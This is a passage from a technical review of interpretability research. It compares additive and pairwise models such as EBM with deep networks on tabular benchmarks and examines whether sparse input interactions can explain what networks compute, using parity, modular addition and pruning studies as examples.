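where β is a constant called the intercept, each fᵢ is a curve for one column, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of columns. The second sum usually covers only some of the pairs. The curves can have any shape, so a risk that rises in both cold and hot weather is still a single-column effect. In classification, F is normally the log odds, and the limit to pairs applies on that scale.

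The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It starts with a constant and cycles through the columns, fitting a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one column at a time and adding a small fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve. After many such rounds, it holds the curves fixed and scores pairs of columns with an algorithm called FAST. FAST splits each column of a pair at a threshold, which sorts the cases into four groups, and calculates how much the squared error would fall if the model corrected each group's average error. The EBM keeps the highest-scoring pairs and fits their surfaces by the same boosting procedure.

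Because FAST checks every pair directly, it can find two columns that matter only in combination. Suppose the outcome is +1 when two yes-or-no columns agree and −1 when they differ. Neither column has an effect on its own, but the average outcome for each of the four combinations of values is +1 or −1, so the pair gets a high score. The method has no equivalent step for sets of three columns.

Neural additive models (NAMs) replace each curve with a small neural network that receives only one column. NODE-GAM uses soft decision trees, trained by gradient descent, and restricts each tree to one column, or to two in its pairwise version. Sparse interaction additive networks (SIANs) start from an ordinary trained network. The method searches that network for interactions, then trains a new model with a separate small network for each group of columns found.

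Using neural networks for the curves doesn't seem to help much by itself. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), NAMs were only slightly better than classical additive models, and worse on some datasets. A version with an extra network that received all the columns did well, especially when the target was a number rather than a class.

### Overall rankings

The most careful recent comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial data and other unsuitable cases. They tried up to 201 settings for each model and also combined predictions from different settings into an ensemble. They rated the models using Elo, a system borrowed from chess, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000 points. A 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets.

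| Model | Type | Default settings | Tuned and ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealMLP | deep network | 1246 | 1569 |
| TabM | deep network | 1348 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1229 | 1446 |
| EBM | single columns and pairs | 1202 | 1292 |
| Linear | single columns, straight lines | 856 | 919 |

With each method at its best, RealMLP would beat EBM on about 83% of datasets and LightGBM would beat it on about 80%. These percentages don't show how large the losses were. On average, the best method for a dataset had 14.4% less error than EBM, 6.4% less than RealMLP and 30.6% less than the linear model. EBM therefore trails the deep networks but is much closer to them than to the linear model.

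EBM comes closer to LightGBM in other studies. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9080 for EBM on 24 real datasets, against 0.9094 for LightGBM. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The difference in tuning may explain part of the disagreement with TabArena. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM were almost level on TabArena too, but tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM and only 90 to EBM. Light tuning can therefore make pairwise terms look sufficient when they aren't.

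*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested CALM, a model that lets a column's curve change with the values of other columns. On 13 of 24 datasets, CALM only tied with an EBM without pairwise terms, so the interactions it could use made no clear difference there. It lost to XGBoost on 15 of the 24. At least four datasets are in both groups, so XGBoost gained something there that CALM's interactions didn't supply.

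Large comparisons that include only interpretable models can't show how those models compare with deep networks, but they do show that some datasets reveal little about which method is better. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 methods on 216 real datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead in classification. "EBM" can also refer to different models in different studies. *FlagGAM* (2026), for example, used it as a baseline with interactions switched off.

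### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The individual TabArena results vary much more than the averages suggest. The table shows scores for tuned and ensembled models. Higher AUC and lower RMSE (the typical size of the error in a predicted number) are better.

| Prediction | Rows | Columns | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
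| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Home-equity credit risk | 10,459 | 23 | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Telecom customers' purchases | 50,000 | 212 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.832 |
| Use of a coupon | 12,684 | 24 | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| Airline satisfaction | 129,880 | 21 | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Insurance expenses | 1,338 | 6 | RMSE | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,535 |
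| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | RMSE | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 | 4.133 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | RMSE | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.109 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 9 | RMSE | 5.142 | 4.226 | 3.384 | 3.125 |
| Activity of drug-like molecules | 5,742 | 1,024 | RMSE | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.754 |

Neither the number of rows nor the number of columns predicts the gap well. EBM matched the network on a table with 50,000 rows and 212 columns, but its squared error was three times the network's on airfoil noise, which has 1,503 rows and five columns. The gaps tend to be larger when the target is a number. EBM achieved 96% of RealMLP's reduction in squared error relative to the linear model for concrete, 88% for airfoils, and about half for proteins and drug-like molecules.

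Small gaps between models' scores are often uninformative. On the diabetes data, even the linear model came within 0.01 of EBM, and each model's score varied by more than 0.02 from one split of the data to another. When the columns predict the outcome poorly or there are few cases, a network may be unable to benefit from complex interactions even if they exist, and equal accuracy then shows only the limit of what models could learn from that data.

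A large accuracy gap between EBM and a deep network isn't direct evidence of higher-order interactions either. The EBM settings in TabArena allow about one pair per column, so EBM can use roughly nine of the 36 possible pairs for proteins and about a thousand of more than 500,000 for the molecules. Some of the missing accuracy could therefore come from omitted pairs. The networks may also have advantages unrelated to interaction order. LightGBM can use interactions among many columns, yet on airfoil noise it accounts for only about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between EBM and RealMLP. A cleaner experiment would train the same boosted trees twice, once with every pair available but no larger interactions, and once with no limit on interaction size.

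Tabular foundation models, which researchers train in advance on many tables and then apply to new ones, have also raised the standard for comparison. In predicting bankruptcies of Polish companies, the foundation model TabPFNv2 reached an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.964 for EBM, 0.963 for RealMLP and 0.957 for LightGBM. TabPFNv2 ranked 1.9% of pairs of companies wrongly, while EBM ranked 3.6% wrongly. Someone comparing only the other three models might have concluded that pairwise interactions were enough.

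The newer foundation models are stronger still. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* names RealTabPFN v2.5 as the best of them on TabArena's leaderboard. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest foundation models win about 83% of the time on TabBench V2, a classification benchmark from the company NeuralkAI. That benchmark compares them with boosted trees and ordinary networks, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between them and pairwise models.

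### Models built from a network's own interactions

EBM chooses its pairs from the data, so its accuracy is weak evidence of which interactions a particular network uses. The SIAN method detects interactions in a trained network. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, applied it to two medical datasets. They trained an ordinary network, scored its interactions, and trained a new additive model with only the groups they had detected. The largest groups had four columns for Diabetes and three for Heart Disease.

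| Dataset | Test cases | Original network | Model from detected interactions | All single columns and pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 154 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Heart Disease | 61 | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.853 |

The new models were slightly less accurate, misclassifying four more patients for Diabetes and two more for Heart Disease. If the two Diabetes models disagreed on 12 patients, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen by chance about 39% of the time. The results are equally consistent with the detected interactions being sufficient and with a real loss of several percentage points. They also provide no evidence that groups of three or four columns helped, since the models with all pairs did at least as well. For Heart Disease, a model with no interactions also scored 0.853.

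The new model can have similar accuracy to the network without reproducing its predictions. The two Diabetes models made 38 and 42 errors, so they could disagree on as few as four patients or as many as 80. Training the additive model to predict the network's log odds instead of the patients' diagnoses would be a more direct test. R² on new patients would then measure how much of the network's behaviour the detected interactions capture.

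Refaeli and colleagues also varied the interaction order on a larger dataset of bicycle rentals, with 3,476 test cases. Accuracy rose from 0.916 with selected pairs to 0.918 with groups of up to three columns and 0.930 with groups of up to four. But including every pair gave 0.923, so pairs alone could achieve more than half of the improvement. The difference between using every pair and using groups of up to four is only about 22 test cases, and all these comparisons use a single split of the data.

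*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) searched for interactions in a tabular foundation model and gave an EBM four of them. The EBM did better with these than with pairs chosen by FAST, and it ranked above XGBoost across the PMLB regression datasets. This suggests that choosing the right pairs can matter more than having many. However, Erickson and colleagues found that PMLB contains many versions of artificial functions, some of which have very few interactions by design. If the comparison included these functions, they would favour a model with four pairs.

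### The asthma study

In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026) report a case where simple interactions fell well short. They predicted children's daily asthma visits to a hospital and its affiliated clinics in coastal Virginia from air pollution, weather, neighbourhood conditions and COVID cases. The data covered 10,250 visits from 42 zip codes between 2018 and 2023.

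| Model | Parameters | R² on zip codes not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear effects on the log of the visit rate | 28 | 0.270 |
| Sparse model with squares and products of two variables | about 45 | 0.399 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | about 73,000 | 0.645 |

The researchers also allowed more terms, up to all 83 candidates, but the gains tapered off after about 40. Sparsity therefore explains little of the gap, but the form of the terms could explain much more. A squared term lets a curve bend only once, and a product term allows only a very restricted kind of surface, whereas an EBM can fit curves and surfaces of almost any shape. The sparse model also had no interactions involving the day of the week or the month. Fitting an EBM to the same data would show how much of the network's advantage remains when the single-column curves and pair surfaces are not restricted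 to squares and products.

The network may also have learned to infer the date from its inputs. Colen and colleagues held out zip codes but not days, so the training data contained other zip codes on the same days as the test data. The weather was similar across the region, and the COVID count was the same everywhere, so together these inputs nearly identify the date. A flexible network could learn which weeks were bad for asthma in some zip codes and predict the same for others. This would raise R² without revealing any interaction between pollution and weather. Holding out whole years would test whether this happened.

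### What equal accuracy says about a network

Even if an additive or pairwise model exactly matched a deep network's accuracy, the network's own interactions would remain undetermined. Suppose two yes-or-no columns, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, always agree in the data. The functions x1, x2 and x1x2 then make the same prediction for every row. But if a researcher takes a row where both columns are 1 and masks columns by setting them to 0, x1 shows an effect only for column 1, x2 shows one only for column 2, and x1x2 shows only a pair effect, because its output is 1 only when neither column is masked.

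Real columns are rarely identical, but correlated columns cause the same problem. If two measurements are nearly equal, their product is nearly the square of either one, so a curve fitted to one column can replace a pairwise term. An interaction can also stand in for a variable missing from the table. In the asthma study, the strongest interaction was between nitrogen dioxide and temperature. Colen and colleagues suspect that it partly reflects ozone, which they left out because the local monitors didn't measure it in winter. On days with ozone readings, including ozone in the linear model reduced the apparent risk from temperature.

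An EBM would have no AND effects above order two under any fixed baseline, because each of its terms depends on at most two columns. A network with the same accuracy could still have higher-order effects, because accuracy doesn't constrain its output on the unrealistic rows that masking can create.

The two kinds of evidence also count different things. A masked-output study counts the effects for one row, where each column takes either its actual value or its baseline. An EBM needs curves and surfaces that cover every value that might appear. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, EBMs averaged 2,278 components on the real datasets, so a low-order model can still have many components.

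### Why tables say little about text and images

A column in a table means the same thing in every row, so a curve for blood pressure is useful. The hundredth word of a review or a pixel in the corner of a photograph has no fixed meaning. A pairwise model of a 300-word text would need surfaces for 44,850 pairs of positions, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each surface would have 2.5 billion entries. The model would still have to learn the phrase "never fails" separately at every position where it might appear.

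People have also combined some of the raw measurements in a table before a model is trained on it. The Diabetes data, for example, include body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, so a model that uses this single column already benefits from an interaction between two measurements. Networks for images and text have to construct such features themselves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives a related reason why decision trees don't outperform networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features: each split in a tree considers only one feature.

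TabArena excludes tables made from images, text and audio, and has no dataset with more than 250,000 training rows. Its results are good evidence that pairwise interactions are enough, or nearly enough, for some ordinary prediction problems. They don't measure how many words or image patches interact in a large language model or an image classifier.

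## Dense functions that networks learn, and the limits of input-output evidence

Networks can also learn functions that no short list of small interactions describes. Ren and colleagues list five exceptions to their claim of sparsity, each of which breaks at least one assumption of their theorem. The table shows how they look with ten input variables:

| Exception | AND basis | Fourier basis | Do OR terms help? |
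| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise in the outputs | dense | dense | no |
| Output switches with each extra visible variable | dense | one term | no |
| OR over many patches | dense | dense | yes, one term is enough |
| Sine of a sum | usually dense | usually dense | no |
| Parity of a string of bits | dense | one term | no |

### The five exceptions

OR terms don't help with noise because the OR formula adds and subtracts as many outputs as the AND formula. The group deals with noise by adjusting the outputs slightly before counting, as described earlier.

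In the second exception, the output is +1 when an odd number of variables are visible and −1 when an even number are. This parity function is a single Fourier term but is dense in the AND basis, as shown earlier. Adding OR terms doesn't help, because over all maskings, any AND or OR of fewer than ten variables has zero correlation with the parity of all ten. A surrogate built only from those terms therefore can't have an R² above 0.

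A function that depends only on the number of visible variables can still be sparse. All sets of the same size have the same effect in such a function, so it is sparse if only the lowest orders are active. For example, the squared fraction of visible words has just 55 effects.

The sky example is the easiest to fix. Ren and colleagues suggest treating "any of these patches is blue" as a single concept, which is likely to leave the rest of the output sparse. Similar rules can be harder to fix. "At least two of ten patches are blue" needs 11 OR effects, but "at least six of ten" needs 386 non-zero AND effects or 638 non-zero OR effects. Only 56 of those 386 AND effects pass the 5% threshold, and using only those 56 gives an output of 21 when eight patches are visible, where the correct output is 1.

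Ren and colleagues' periodic example is the sine of the sum of the visible variables. If each variable adds a quarter turn, the output cycles through 0, 1, 0 and −1. With ten variables, 758 effects are salient whether the function is written with only AND terms or only OR terms. In the Fourier basis, the function has 512 coefficients of equal size, so a surrogate with 100 of them has an R² of about 0.2. But if each variable adds only 0.1 radians, the sine is almost a straight line over the whole range, and only the ten single-variable effects are salient.

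Ren and colleagues tested the last exception with the small parity network described earlier, which had a high masking exponent and perfect accuracy on its training strings. But they drew those 1,000 ten-digit strings at random, so the training set included only about 640 of the 1,024 possible strings. Perfect accuracy on these doesn't show that the network had learned parity for the others.

Counting interactions in this network wouldn't necessarily reveal a dense function either. If masking replaces a digit with 0, masking a digit that is already 0 changes nothing. For a string with five 1s, a perfect parity network would then have only 31 salient AND effects, close to the average of 29 for OPT-1.3B. The function would look sparse because there are 1,024 candidate interactions, even though it is as dense as possible over the five 1s.

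### Inside networks trained on parity

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to predict the parity of the same three bits of each 40-bit string. The network soon fitted its 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy on new strings stayed near chance until much later, when it jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

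After the jump, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. In five runs, this left 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. A standard design for this task uses eight neurons, one for each possible pattern of the three bits, and the researchers also found a six-neuron variant. They speculate, based only on the number of neurons, that the trained networks use one of these designs. Training never found a third design, which needs only four neurons and works from the sum of the three bits without detecting any pattern.

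All these designs predict the same class for every string, so their interactions are identical if v is the predicted class, even though one design matches patterns and another adds up bits.

The extracted effects don't describe the eight-neuron design well either. For an input where all three bits are +1, with bits masked by setting them to −1, the AND formula gives a constant of −1, +2 for each bit, −4 for each pair and +8 for all three, which add up to the correct output of +1. But only one of the network's eight neurons is active for any string. So even a network made entirely of AND detectors may not contain the ANDs that the formula finds, or add up their effects.

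*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a network's weights make steady progress towards a parity solution while its accuracy still looks flat. Interactions extracted from the network's outputs during that period could easily miss this progress.

### Inside networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on this task with p = 23. Each neuron's input weights, plotted against the numbers 0 to 22, formed a cosine wave with a single frequency. Its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase (starting angle). These waves are functions of the numbers 0 to 22, so they aren't the parity patterns of the masking studies.

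The doubled phase makes the method work. Suppose a neuron adds cos(ωx + φ) and cos(ωy + φ), squares the total, and multiplies it by cos(ωz + 2φ) for each possible answer z. Multiplying this out gives one term proportional to

cos(ω(x + y − z)),

which is largest when z is the correct answer. Most of the other terms depend on φ. The phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around a circle, so those terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Adding all 11 frequencies then leaves the highest peak at the correct answer. (Two peaks half as high remain at 2x and 2y, and He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator".)

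A masking study of this network would have two input variables and four outputs. It could find at most two single effects and one pair effect, so the result would be sparse and low-order and would match the outputs exactly. It would not reveal the waves, which He and colleagues found by examining the weights.

The masked function can also become dense when a network adds more numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a design for a network that adds three numbers, with 56 neurons for each frequency. The network's scores are sums of cosines of the total. If a similar network added ten numbers and researchers masked a number by setting it to 0, v would be a periodic function of a sum, much like the fourth exception.

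Other networks use the same kind of solution. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model on a more complex arithmetic task and found a neuron that almost perfectly matched the predicted wave for frequency 11. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites earlier studies that found similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. However, Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network with only one neuron needn't settle on a single frequency.

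### Turning one hard function into many easy ones

A language model that writes out intermediate steps can avoid computing a dense function all at once. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to compute the parity of k secret bits in a 30-bit string. Without intermediate steps, the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with k. When the training text also gave the running parity after each secret bit, the number needed grew only linearly.

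Each written step needs only the previous result and one new bit. For ten secret bits that are all 1, with 0 as the baseline, the direct function has 1,023 non-zero AND effects, while the written steps have 20 in total. The five steps that start from a previous result of 1 have three effects each, and the other five have one each, because masking a result that is already 0 changes nothing. Wen and colleagues found that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, became concentrated on the bits each step needed in their trained models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, attention in pretrained language models was also sparser when the text included reasoning steps.

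A model's output can be a dense function of the original question even when each step involves only low-order interactions. *Parrot Mind* (2023) gives an example in which a model writes "54 - 28 = 26". Because "26" depends only on the tokens just before it, masking the text would reveal a few small interactions. Those interactions wouldn't explain why the model chose 54 and 28.

The steps don't have to be readable text. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model learns parity one bit at a time by passing its own internal vectors forward as extra tokens. Researchers could still mask the original bits, but they would have no written steps to examine.

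Counting looks dense or sparse depending on what v measures. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models often failed to count the r's in "strawberry" without writing out steps. If v is the number a model reports, each r adds 1. Suppose instead that a passage mentions 12 touchdowns, and v is 1 if the model answers "12" when asked how many there were and 0 otherwise. A perfect counter then has a single AND effect of order 12, because masking any touchdown changes the answer. About one in 4,096 random masks would leave all 12 visible, so a surrogate fitted to a few thousand masks could easily miss the effect. The surrogate would then explain none of the variance, because masking other words doesn't change v. Real models' log odds change more gradually, but effects like this may contribute to the poor fits on DROP, where many questions involve counting or adding.

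### Compositional sparsity

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a function as compositionally sparse if it can be built from steps that each use at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of input variables. A step's inputs can include the results of earlier steps. Parity over n bits qualifies, since it takes n − 1 steps with two inputs each.

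A compositionally sparse function can be dense in every basis used so far. Suppose ten words form five pairs, and a pair is "on" when its first word is visible and its second is masked. The output is +1 if an even number of pairs are on and −1 otherwise. This function takes nine two-input steps to compute: five to check the pairs and four to combine the results. But it has 242 salient effects whether it is written with only AND terms or only OR terms. In the Fourier basis, all 1,024 coefficients are the same size, so 100 terms give an R² of about 0.1.

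Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof rewrites the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. They argue that deep networks succeed by exploiting this structure, and cite a result that deep networks can approximate such functions with far fewer parameters than networks with one hidden layer may need. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) derive similar guarantees for deep networks whose weights are limited in size, including bounds on the error after training.

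Almost every practical function is compositionally sparse, so finding this property in a network reveals little. Sparse interactions over the original inputs are a much stronger claim, and the parity examples show that a function can be compositionally sparse without having them. Compositional sparsity also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all compositionally sparse functions from inputs and outputs alone. Danhofer and colleagues argue that examples of the intermediate steps can remove this obstacle, and the parity experiments by Wen and colleagues are consistent with that argument.

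### Whether networks compute through their interactions

The strongest claim about interactions is that a network detects these groups of inputs and adds up their effects. The parity and modular addition networks show why closely matching a network's outputs can't establish this. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They write that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models" and that AND and OR interactions aren't the only possible representation. They recommend these interactions as an "analytical lens".

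They still present interactions as more fundamental than neurons, partly because interactions carry over between models and individual neurons don't. Modular addition is a counterexample to part of this argument. A neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights, but He and colleagues found the same wave structure in every training run, so an internal mechanism can recur even when individual neurons don't match.

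Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using heads instead of words as the variables. They studied three groups of layers (1 to 3, 14 to 16, and 30 to 32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

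Models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned with an additive surrogate or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions also accounted for more of the surrogate's variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The pruning result suggests that the interactions are useful, but with 111 test questions, accuracy has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found that an additive method did about as well, in a comparison that used far fewer ProxySPEX runs.

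The experiment's design could also create some of the interactions. When the researchers switched off some heads in a layer, they scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate. With 16 of 32 heads left, for example, they doubled each head's output. The effect of one head therefore depended on how many others in its layer were on, even if the heads did unrelated work. Measuring accuracy adds interactions too, because a question counts as right or wrong however narrowly the model chose its answer. Neither effect alone explains why interactions grew with depth. Repeating the experiment with log odds and no rescaling would show how much of the pattern remains.

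Even without these problems, the study would show which heads matter together but not what they compute. Circuit studies could show that, because they trace how internal components produce a behaviour. For the three-bit parity networks, researchers could record how the six or eight remaining neurons respond to all eight patterns of the relevant bits. If each neuron in an eight-neuron network responded to just one pattern, the speculation by Merrill and colleagues would be right.

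In a language model, researchers could look for a component that activates only when "never" and "fails" are both present. They could then switch it off, extract the interactions again, and check whether the pair's effect disappears while the effects of other interactions stay about the same. If this happened in many sentences, it would be good evidence that the model computes with that interaction. If the effects of many unrelated groups of words changed as well, the interaction would look more like a summary of several overlapping processes. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the whole network encodes each interaction, so no single component has to match it. But unless they also say what should happen inside the network when researchers change it, no such experiment could count against their claim.
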